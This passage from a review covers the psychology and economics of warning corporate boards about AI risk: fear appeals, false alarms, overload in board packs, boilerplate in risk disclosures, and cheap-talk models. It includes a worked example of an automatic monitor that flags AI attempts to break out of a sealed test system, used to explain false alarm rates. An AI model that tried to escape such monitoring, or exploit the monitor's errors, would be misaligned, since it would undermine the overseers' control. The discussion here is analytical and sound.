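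*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) offers a general explanation. People respond to how a risk makes them feel as well as to its likelihood, whereas most theories of choice assume that they weigh outcomes by likelihood. A mental picture of a disaster is about equally vivid at a 1% chance and at 10%. The alarmed version of the invented board paper creates such a picture with the sentence "the next mass-casualty attack could begin with our product", without giving the likelihood of an attack.

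People handle small probabilities badly even when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered about the same premium to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. In another, people making imaginary managerial decisions rarely asked for the probabilities at all. In insurance experiments, people often treated a risk below some threshold as zero and paid little or nothing to cover it, while above the threshold they paid much more than the expected loss. A board could make both mistakes at a single meeting by spending heavily on a danger one director had just read about and nothing on a slightly less likely one.

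Sunstein's criticism of probability neglect assumes that somebody can estimate the probability. Where nobody can, as may be the case with speculative risks, he thinks people might do well to concentrate on the worst case. A director who first asks how bad an AI accident could be is therefore not necessarily neglecting probability, since the safety team may have no defensible figure to give her. If the team has even a wide range, she needs to see it next to the description of the disaster.

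### Does fear lead to action?

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. Health campaigns use fear appeals constantly, so researchers have run hundreds of experiments on them. The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. On this model, a reader first judges whether the danger is serious and concerns her. If she thinks it is and does, she becomes afraid and considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she can carry it out (self-efficacy). She deals with the danger if she thinks both are true, and otherwise deals with her fear, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes as a way of shutting out the threatening information.

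Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had already described such defenses in 1953. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarizes how people avoid thinking about the subject, turn against whoever raised it, or forget the message and play down the threat. Suppose a safety team tells directors that a model could help kill millions of people but doesn't propose a way to reduce the danger. On Witte's model, some directors would decide that the team is hysterical. If the team adds that a six-week delay would cut the harmful requests that get through from 30 in 1,000 to 3, the directors have a way to deal with the danger and less need to deny it.

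The experiments support part of this theory. Researchers usually measure the effects as the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of individual scores. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) converts the results of a meta-analysis by Witte and Allen (2000) to this scale. Telling readers that the recommended action works had effects of 0.26 to 0.34 on attitudes, intentions and behavior, and telling them that they can carry it out had effects of 0.23 to 0.35.

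Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and found that fear appeals had a modest average effect of 0.29. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the frightening message would be closer to the recommended view than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Appeals that included a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. This supports the idea that efficacy statements help, but contradicts the stronger claim that fear backfires without them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

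They also compared moderate with high levels of fear and found almost no difference. Only 21 samples allowed this comparison, and the margin of error was wide enough that more fear could produce a useful gain or a harmful loss in persuasion. Still, there is no good evidence that a writer who has already described a mass-casualty attack would persuade more people by describing it more graphically.

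Other researchers are much more skeptical. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok published a meta-analysis in 2013 that included only effects on behavior. Bigsby and Albarracín report that it found no clear overall effect of fear across eight comparisons, but an effect of 0.31 when readers had high efficacy of both kinds. Kok and colleagues repeated their criticism in a 2018 article, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on it. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, critics accused them of taking a one-sided view of the literature.

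Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measures, because fear changes people's stated intentions more reliably than their behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behavior, and in it, a frightening flipchart did not increase tetanus vaccination. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined 13 experiments on road safety messages, which frightened people a great deal but had no significant effect on their driving.

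This gap may be narrower on a board. A driver has to remember the message on every trip for years, while a director can vote for a delay an hour after reading about the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). Directors also know they have the power to delay a release, but they may doubt that a delay would help. Bigsby and Albarracín found across 158 comparisons that fear appeals worked better when they explained that the recommended action was effective, while reassuring readers about their own ability made no difference. However, nearly all this research concerns dangers to the reader's own health, and directors decide mostly about dangers to strangers.

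The research on fear appeals also measures persuasion, and a message can persuade people without helping them judge the risk accurately. A message that frightened a board into a pointless delay would count as a success in these experiments. Writers may not even be able to predict whether a message will persuade. In *Reactions to threatening health messages*, participants expected highly threatening health booklets to raise readers' sense of risk and to get better ratings than mild ones. Earlier experiments with the same booklets had found the opposite. A worried safety team may be similarly wrong about how a board will react to its most frightening draft.

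### Messages about AI and human extinction

Critics often say that talk of existential risk from AI (human extinction or a comparable disaster) distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

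Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the many tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

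These results count against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes people worry less about others, but a board's time is limited. If a meeting has 40 minutes for AI risk and the directors spend 35 of them on extinction, only five are left for fraud and discrimination, however concerned everyone is about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions, arguing that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence about individuals' concerns and leaves open whether existential risk takes over agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

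People also differ in how bad they think extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which step is worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Someone who counts the victims will choose the first step, while someone who thinks mainly about the loss of all future generations will choose the second.

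Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the second step was worse. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people in a short text to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also told people that survivors would eventually build a wonderful future. In an American sample the figures were 19%, 39% and 67%. The added texts contained no information about how likely extinction was. A few sentences about future generations in a board paper could therefore change how much directors care about a risk without changing how likely they think it is. Including such sentences is not necessarily manipulation, since leaving them out would also affect directors' judgment, and philosophers disagree about which answer is right.

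A high probability also does not determine what people want done. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%, while their median threshold for giving it the very highest priority was 30%. When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, but another group asked to rank eight issues placed it sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

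Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities. In one experiment, they first asked people about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the threshold for making extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how people divided resources between extinction and other issues. In another, they spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. The training did not change priorities, and people who took it gave a lower median estimate of the chance of extinction, 5% instead of 12%. If directors are similar, a safety team could convince them that a catastrophe is quite likely and still not get a larger budget. The team would have to show directors the budget to find out what they would give up to fund more safety work.

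In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health work better than warnings about extinction. Some of these researchers work for groups that want to mobilize the public. But a safety team with evidence of a biological risk can't warn directors about unemployment instead, even if they find unemployment easier to imagine.

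### Repeated warnings

Most tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area during the warning period. If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, areas with more of them should suffer more casualties when a tornado does come. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with different shares of false alarms and adjusted for other influences on casualties. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms, roughly the gap between a typical area and a fairly bad one, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

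The outcome here is deaths, which no laboratory experiment can study. But false alarms were not randomly assigned to areas, so the areas with the most of them may differ from others in ways that the adjustments missed. The data also don't include what people did when they heard each warning.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants repeatedly decide whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did nothing and the roads froze. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often it gave a false alarm by recommending salt on a night that turned out to be warm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led people to follow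 the advice more often and make better decisions.

The two studies are compatible. False alarms can erode trust, as the tornado data suggest, and giving a probability may protect it because people then know in advance how often to expect nothing to happen. A warm night is no surprise after a forecast of a 30% chance of ice, but it makes a flat instruction to salt the roads look like a mistake. However, the participants were playing a game with quick feedback, and a safety team that gives its board one serious warning a year can't build trust the same way.

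False alarms are a serious problem in hospitals. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco. In 31 days they counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent. Specially trained nurses checked 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms and found that 89% were false. Staff who work among such alarms may respond slowly, turn the volume down or switch some off, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 reported incidents involving alarms over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal.

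### Why most alerts about rare events are wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Imagine that an AI company tests its models for attempts to break out of a sealed computer system, and that 1 test in 1,000 involves a real breach. An automatic monitor catches 90% of real breaches and wrongly raises an alert in 5% of safe tests. In 100,000 tests, one would expect these results:

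| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe test | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 alerts, 90 are real, or about 1.8%. A director who hears that the monitor "catches 90% of breaches" could easily think that an alert means a 90% chance of a breach. This confuses the share of breaches that cause alerts with the share of alerts that come from breaches. When safe tests outnumber breaches by 999 to 1, even a small error rate among the safe tests produces far more false alerts than real ones.

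Stopping may still be the right response. The alert has raised the chance of a breach from 0.1% to 1.8%, and whether that justifies stopping depends on the costs. Suppose halting a test and investigating costs $2 million, and an undetected breach would cost $500 million. Ignoring an alert then has an expected loss of about $8.9 million, so the company should stop, even though it will nearly always find nothing. With these error rates, stopping is worthwhile whenever the harm it prevents is more than about 57 times the cost of stopping.

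The company could also run a second check before it decides. If another monitor is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, a second alert raises the probability that the breach is real to about 24%. However, two monitors trained on the same data will probably both flag the same harmless behavior, so independence is a strong assumption. An investigation by a person may provide better evidence, if the company can wait for it.

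A sensible policy of stopping can look foolish to a board. If the company runs 1,000 tests a year, it should expect about 51 alerts, with a 41% chance that none will be real. In that case, the directors would see about fifty expensive interruptions and no breach, and somebody would probably suggest making the monitor less sensitive. That might be right if the company had misjudged the costs, but a year without a real breach is weak evidence that it had. The board could judge the policy more fairly if the safety team told it beforehand to expect about fifty false alarms for each real one.

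### The case for alarm

Understating a danger also does harm. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to critics, including the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 dismissed warnings of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. It argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. To answer this argument, the critics would need to show that the probability is low enough. Calling the danger hypothetical doesn't show that, and neither does uncertainty about the probability.

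Calm language can lead people to disregard a risk altogether. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%. AI companies can cause a similar reaction by reporting risk per use. A company that handles a billion conversations a day should expect one failure a day at a rate of one per billion conversations, even though that rate sounds negligible.

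Overstating and understating a risk also differ in how much they can cost. Suppose a six-week delay costs a company $60 million and might prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the disaster by more than 6 in 10,000. If the true reduction is almost zero and an alarmed board delays anyway, it wastes at most $60 million. If the true reduction is 1 in 100 and a reassured board goes ahead, the expected net loss is $940 million. The loss from a needless delay can't exceed the cost of the delay, but the expected loss from going ahead grows with the size of the disaster. A delay also shows up in the company's accounts as lost revenue within months, whereas a board that takes a 1% risk of disaster will look as if it made a good decision 99 times in 100.

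This reason to act on small probabilities doesn't depend on exaggerating them. A director who knows the figures in this example would vote for the delay even if the paper said, accurately, that disaster was very unlikely. The $60 million limit applies to a single decision, so a safety team that overstates the danger before every release costs the company that much each time. After several such warnings, directors may not believe the team when the risk really is 1 in 100.

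## Research on overload and routine warnings

Alarm fatigue comes from false warnings, but readers can also miss a true warning because it is in a table deep in a long report or because they read the same words last quarter. Researchers have measured this effect, tedium, by testing people's judgment as they receive more information and by counting repeated and vague sentences in companies' annual reports.

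### How many figures people can use

Accounting researchers became interested in information overload around 1970, when there were early moves to expand companies' published accounts and it was unclear whether readers would benefit. *Information overload research in accounting* (Hartmann and Weißenberger, 2023) reviews 57 papers. In the most common kind of experiment, participants use pieces of information about a company, known as cues, to judge whether it is likely to go bankrupt, and the researchers vary the number of cues.

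The best-known example is Chewning and Harrell (1990), *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, which used regression to work out which cues had influenced each participant's judgments. Some participants used more cues as they received more. Others used significantly fewer when the number they received rose from six to eight, and they were not aware of it.

Eight cues is not a general limit. Chewning and Harrell sorted people into the two groups by how many cues they used, so the drop in the overloaded group partly reflects the sorting. Using fewer cues also does not prove that someone judged worse. Researchers can tell which cues people use only if the cues are uncorrelated, and real companies' figures rarely are. Hypothetical companies can have uncorrelated figures, but they provide no real bankruptcies to check the answers against.

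Studies that did measure accuracy had mixed results. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that beyond some point more information tends to reduce accuracy. But among the studies that simply added cues, two found that accuracy rose and then fell, two found only a fall, one found no effect, and two found gains under some conditions. In one of the last two, a 1980 study, people predicted bankruptcies somewhat better when they received balance sheets and income statements as well as financial ratios, but adding the notes to the accounts brought no further improvement. Hwang, Lin and Lin reached a firmer conclusion in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, which pooled 31 bankruptcy experiments. They found that adding new kinds of information and repeating old kinds both made decisions worse.

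The evidence is more consistent on how people use information. In five of the studies that Hartmann and Weißenberger review, people used a smaller share of the information as the amount grew. Most studies found no significant link between the amount of information and confidence, so confidence tended to match accuracy less closely as the amount grew. In an experiment by Stocks and Tuttle (1998), people with more cues reported using more of them but were worse at identifying which ones had influenced them. A director who has read 300 pages might similarly feel well prepared while relying on only a few facts.

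Overload does not always make people complacent. Blocher and colleagues (1986) found that internal auditors with more information were more likely to rate reports as high risk, though this depended on whether they saw tables or graphs. In another experiment, more information made people less likely to keep backing a failing course of action, but beyond a certain amount it made them more likely to.

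Most of these experiments tested individuals. Stocks and Harrell (1995) compared individuals with groups and found that groups used more cues when given more, while individuals did not. The groups also became more accurate. An earlier experiment had found no such advantage in accuracy, so the evidence that a board copes better than its members would separately is weak. Groups might do better if their members notice different things, but discussion won't help directors with pages that none of them have read.

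Impink and colleagues (2021) studied stock analysts doing their normal work. As regulation added to company filings, the analysts' forecasts became more accurate up to a point, then less accurate. Analysts who followed more companies took longer to respond, and a director who sits on four boards is in a similar position. The study was not a randomized experiment, but it suggests that analysts had too much to read even though they are paid to read these documents.

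These findings suggest that directors may not realize when they are overloaded, and that asking them whether they have enough information is a poor way to find out. The findings don't show how many pages directors can manage, because six or eight cues would fit on an index card.

### The length of board papers

Much of the data on board papers comes from Board Intelligence, a company that sells software for producing them and so benefits when boards think their papers are too long. *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), which the company wrote with the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, draws on responses from 1,857 people at 1,676 organizations since 2018. The average board pack had 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019. Pantelides estimates that it would take 7 to 20 hours to read, and has heard that directors spend about four.

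A director who spends four hours on a 220-page pack has about 65 seconds for each page. At the reading speeds behind the estimate of 7 to 20 hours, that director would get through 44 to 126 pages. The four-hour figure is only anecdotal, but 63% of respondents were not confident that directors had fully read the pack. Directors may also receive it late. They always get papers five working days before the meeting in only 48% of organizations.

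The respondents had used a self-assessment tool or a cost calculator that the two organizations offer. People who are happy with their board papers have less reason to use these, so the figures for dissatisfaction are probably too high. The page counts should be more reliable, and sources with less commercial interest describe packs that are at least as long. ICAEW's *Information overload*, an interview study by a British accountancy body, found that packs in financial services often exceed a thousand pages. Governance Intelligence reports that directors can receive 300 to more than 500 pages across board and committee meetings in a short period.

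Large companies have had long board packs for years. Board Agenda (2017) reported on an earlier survey by the same institute and Board Intelligence, which found that packs averaged more than 250 pages at organizations with a turnover above £500 million. Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* gives 294 pages for companies of that size, and nearly 600 pages a month including committee packs.

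It is less clear whether boards have more time to discuss this material. Pantelides reports a 34% rise in the number of board and committee meetings since 2019, while Board Intelligence's *In the boardroom, size matters* found that the frequency and length of board meetings had stayed largely the same. Figures for the time spent on each agenda item are scarcer. A board that covers 12 items in a four-hour meeting has an average of 20 minutes per item, and a ten-minute presentation takes half of that. If biosecurity had its own agenda item, the directors in the invented example would have ten minutes left to find the row on page 61, work out what it meant and decide whether to delay the release.

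### Counting repetition and vagueness

Board papers are confidential, so researchers can't easily study their wording. They can instead study the 10-K, the annual report that every public company in the United States must file. In its risk factors section, the company warns of the most significant risks it faces. Companies write these warnings for investors and with lawsuits in mind, but the filings still show what happens to warnings that an organization must repeat every year.

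*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analyzed 75,991 reports from 1996 to 2013. A computer program counted several features of the text, and the table shows four of them.

| Feature | What the program counted | Median report |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Sentences that appear word for word more than once in the same report | 6% of words |
| Boilerplate | Sentences with four-word phrases that are extremely common across companies that year | 29% of words |
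| Stickiness | Sentences with eight-word phrases from the same company's previous report | 67% of words |
| Specificity | Names of people, places and organizations, and times and numbers | About 51 per 1,000 words |

An AI company could write, "Misuse of our products could harm our reputation and results of operations." That sentence contains no names or numbers, and many other companies could use it. If the company used it again the next year, it would also count as sticky. The sentence "In March, our filters let through 30 of 1,000 harmful requests" contains a date and two numbers, and the company would have to revise it after the next test.

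The median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. The amount of boilerplate and text repeated from the previous year roughly tripled, and specificity fell. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth: fair value (what assets are currently worth), internal controls and risk factors. Regulators had introduced new requirements on all three. Companies for which a requirement was probably less relevant still wrote more, often in boilerplate.

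These measures describe wording, so a sentence can score badly on all of them and still be useful. If a risk has not changed since last year, an accurate description of it may not change either. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises caution about any single finding from such a broad study. Dyer and colleagues take no position on whether the trends are bad for investors.

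Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) tested whether wording matters to readers by counting the names and numbers in risk factors. More specific risk factors were associated with stronger market reactions and with analysts who were better at assessing a company's risk. The study also found that risk factors were less specific than other parts of the 10-K. Companies chose how specifically to write, so those that wrote more specifically may have differed in other ways, such as having clearer risks to describe. Still, people seem to react more to a warning that could only be about one company.

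Readers can miss important changes to repeated text. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared companies' reports with their earlier ones. According to a summary of an early version of their work, ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018), changes in the text strongly predicted later moves in the company's stock price, but there was little reaction when the report came out. Investors had money at stake and access to both versions, but they mostly failed to compare them, or at least to act on what they found.

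Directors probably face the same problem with a quarterly risk report. If 95% of the text is the same as last time, a reader learns to skim, and may also skim the 5% that has changed. A company could easily reduce this problem by marking every change since the previous report. Marking changes wouldn't help with a serious danger that hasn't changed, like the one marked "amber, unchanged" in the invented board paper.

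### Warnings about AI in company filings

AI has quickly become a routine warning. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, from the business research group The Conference Board, reports that the share of large American companies in the S&P 500 index that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, gives 58% for 2024. The 72% in that headline comes from an earlier Conference Board count of only the filings available by mid-August 2025.

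In 2023, one in eight companies warned investors about AI. By 2025, most did, so investors can now learn little from the presence of a warning and have to look at what it contains.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, examined more than 30,000 filings from companies of all sizes. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. But 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk and not in the description of their business. Some of them may worry about competitors or hackers who use AI, while others may have copied a paragraph from their peers.

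The researchers then read the AI warnings of 50 companies closely, including the ten largest American technology companies. Legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, were the most common, followed by the risk of losing out to competitors. Vague wording was common in every group, though the researchers did not measure how common. Meta told investors that there are "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", a warning that would apply equally to any other company in the field. The technology companies often blamed harm to society on other people's misuse of AI and rarely on their own decisions.

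None of the 50 companies, which included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, mentioned dangerous AI capabilities in their filings. A director who relied on these filings would have learned nothing about catastrophic AI risk. The companies' executives may still have been concerned, because companies only have to disclose risks that are material to the business or its investors. They can lawfully leave out a danger that falls mainly on other people.

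Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Ervine (2026) asked half-jokingly in *AI*, a post on a securities law blog, whether AI companies would warn investors that their products might destroy humanity. In a few quick searches, the closest thing she found was warnings that controversial uses of AI could damage a company's reputation. She pointed out that risk factors exist to describe what makes an investment risky and to protect the company from lawsuits, and that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

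The spread of these warnings does not mean that boards understand AI better. According to The Conference Board, the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed expertise in AI rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites a higher figure, 23% of directors being fluent in AI, but it is self-reported.

### Why companies keep writing long warnings

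Companies have good reasons to write long risk disclosures. American law protects a company from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong if it gave investors meaningful warnings alongside them. A company can lose this protection if it leaves out the risk that later materializes, whereas adding another paragraph takes little effort. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes over-disclosure as a defense against shareholders who claim after a well-publicized incident that the company failed to warn them.

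*Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, by the American law firm Katten, explains that a warning that could apply to any company does not give adequate protection from liability. But *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2018) found that judges in 144 lawsuits were less likely to rule a company's risk factors inadequate when they were longer and less specific. One judge, ruling in favor of Motorola, praised its warnings as "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages".

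The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews company filings, seems to create a similar incentive. It was less likely to send a critical letter about risk factors that resembled those of other companies in the industry. Cazier and colleagues also read 200 of these letters. In 57 of them the SEC asked the company to add a risk factor, and in only 7 to remove one. The study shows correlations, and the lawsuit evidence covers only companies that were sued. But a lawyer who has read the same rulings and letters would sensibly advise a client to write more and to copy its peers.

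Companies may also use vague language to obscure sensitive information or skip the work of investigating their own risks. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) examines why companies selling shares keep using boilerplate when it can cost them money and attract lawsuits, and finds that this explanation best fits its data.

People who write board papers have similar incentives. An executive who leaves out a fact that later proves important will probably be blamed for it. If she includes it, even deep in a long paper, she can say that she told the board. Including everything protects the executive more than it informs the directors. A finance chief quoted by Pantelides used the term "saturation bombing" for writing down everything about a subject in the hope that some of it will be relevant.

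But cutting a paper can remove information directors need. Only the tedious version of the invented paper included the comparison group. Shortening a 90-page pack to five pages also gives executives more power over what directors see. Even an honest editor may cut the wrong thing, especially when the risk is speculative and nobody knows in advance which odd test result will matter. A short paper is therefore safer if directors can also get the full one and the safety team has checked the summary of its work.

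### Shorter and layered formats

In 2020 the SEC changed its requirements because companies' risk factors had become increasingly lengthy and generic, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024). A company with more than 15 pages of risk factors must now add a summary of no more than two pages, according to the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* Eichenberger and Zelichov observe in *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies* that risk factors have still grown in number and length since the change. Companies may worry more about lawsuits than about the inconvenience of writing a summary, which they could avoid by staying under 15 pages.

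SEC chair Atkins has suggested moving common hazards, such as natural disasters, into a general list outside the annual report. A board could do the same with its standing risks, leaving more room in each board paper for what is new or needs a decision. Someone would still have to decide which risks belong on the list, and an AI company would be making a serious mistake if it included biosecurity.

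Pantelides recommends short papers with a one-page summary, but warns that rigid page limits can deprive a board of information about complex subjects and push material into appendices, which makes the board pack longer again. This advice comes from practitioners, and no experiment has tested it.

Experiments on condensed information have had mixed results. Chervany and Dickson (1974) gave some people detailed data and others summary statistics, such as averages and ranges. Hartmann and Weißenberger report that the people with summaries made slightly better decisions, though the difference could have been due to chance, and that they took longer. Benbasat and Dexter (1979) found that the worst results came from less analytical thinkers who received condensed data. A summary can remove detail that some readers need to interpret a number.

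Layering, in which readers start with a summary and open the detail behind it if they want to, has done better in at least one test. Kelton and Murthy (2016) studied people's habit of focusing on a company's headline profit and neglecting its components. The habit weakened when readers could click through from the headline figure to its components, but not when the same kind of detail was in footnotes. This suggests that a safety team should put the link to its full test results next to the "97% refused" figure in the summary, not in an appendix. Governance Intelligence reports that companies are already moving reference material from meeting books to online portals. Directors may not open it, however, particularly if they have only four hours to prepare and eleven other items to read about.

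## How executives inform boards and how boards discuss risk

A director who doesn't read the full test results relies on a summary, and the executive who approved it may want a less cautious decision than she would. She may know this and wonder how much of the summary to believe. Economists have worked out how much information the executive can convey to her in that situation. Few researchers have been able to study real board meetings, but psychologists have run many experiments on how groups use the facts their members hold.

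### Reports that nobody can check

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that matters to both parties and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk because the sender faces no penalty for lying and the receiver can't check the message.

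Suppose the danger of releasing an AI model lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the board considers every value equally likely. Only the executive knows the actual value. The board chooses a level of caution on the same scale and wants it to equal the danger. The executive wants it to be 0.05 lower, perhaps because his bonus depends on the launch. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level the board chooses and the level that side wanted. Both sides know all of this except the value of the danger.

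The executive can't credibly report an exact figure for the danger. If the board believed his figures, he would report 0.45 when the danger was 0.50 and get exactly the caution he wanted. A board that expected this would add 0.05 to every figure, he would then subtract 0.10, and his figures would soon be uninformative. Broad categories are more credible. The executive still wants some caution, and if he said "low" when the danger was well inside "medium", he would get much less than he wants.

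If there are three categories, with boundaries at x and y, a board that hears "low" knows only that the danger is between 0 and x, so it sets its caution at the midpoint, x/2. For the other two reports it chooses (x + y)/2 and (y + 1)/2. When the danger is exactly at a boundary, the executive must be indifferent between the reports on either side, because otherwise he would misreport dangers close to it. The caution he wants there must therefore be halfway between the board's two responses. This gives the equations x = y/2 + 0.1 and y = x/2 + 0.6, so x = 0.533 and y = 0.867. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the general formula.

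| True danger | Executive's report | Board's caution | How often the board hears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.533 | "Low" | 0.267 | 53% |
| 0.533 to 0.867 | "Medium" | 0.700 | 33% |
| 0.867 to 1 | "High" | 0.933 | 13% |

A report of "low" danger covers more than half the scale. If the danger is 0.50, the executive says "low" and the board chooses a caution level of 0.267, about half of what it would choose if it knew the true danger. A report of "high" danger is much more precise. An executive who wants less caution has no reason to exaggerate the danger, so the board can take bad news from him more literally than good news.

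Each category is 0.2 narrower than the one below it, which is four times the gap between the two sides, and a fourth category would not fit. With a gap of 0.01, seven categories would fit. With a gap of 0.1, only two would, and "low" would run from 0 to 0.7. At 0.25 or more, "low" would cover the whole scale, so the board could learn nothing from the executive's words. These category counts are upper limits. Another outcome is always possible, in which the executive's words have no connection to the danger and the board rightly ignores them. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired errors in the original proof, but the theorem itself was correct.

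The board's suspicion leaves the executive worse off too. With three categories, the average squared error in the board's choice is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing. If the board simply believed him, the error would be about 0.0025, because its choice would always be too lax by exactly 0.05. This favors trusting executives whose aims are close to the board's, but when the gap exceeds about 0.29, a board does better to ignore the executive than to believe him. Directors who don't know how wide the gap is can't tell which policy is better.

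Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The executive has only an estimate of a speculative risk, and his own wishes may have biased it before he starts to write. The model also has the two sides meet only once, but a real executive reports to the same directors for years and might stay honest to keep their trust. That incentive works well for sales forecasts, which the board can check next quarter, but less well for a 1% chance of catastrophe, because an executive who understates it will probably never be found out.

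### Proof and penalties

Cheap talk is an extreme case. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which senders can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever they say. Senders in those models can reveal much more, depending on what they can prove.

Suppose that the executive can prove that the danger is no higher than its true value. If it is 0.2, he will prove it, since otherwise the board might assume 0.5. Directors then infer from an executive's silence that the danger is above 0.2, and they raise their estimate. That gives an executive with a danger of 0.4 a reason to offer proof too, and the process continues until directors take silence to mean the highest possible danger. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, calls this unraveling, and it results in the board learning everything. The argument requires the directors to know that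 proof was available. If they don't know whether the safety team ran a test, they can't conclude anything from the absence of results.

Now suppose the executive can prove only that the danger is *at least* as high as its true value. He has little use for such proof, because he usually wants the board to think the danger is lower. Sobel finds that this kind of proof creates no new informative outcomes, though it typically rules out some uninformative ones. For example, an executive facing a danger of 1 wants 0.95 caution, so he would rather prove the danger than have the board ignore him and choose 0.5.

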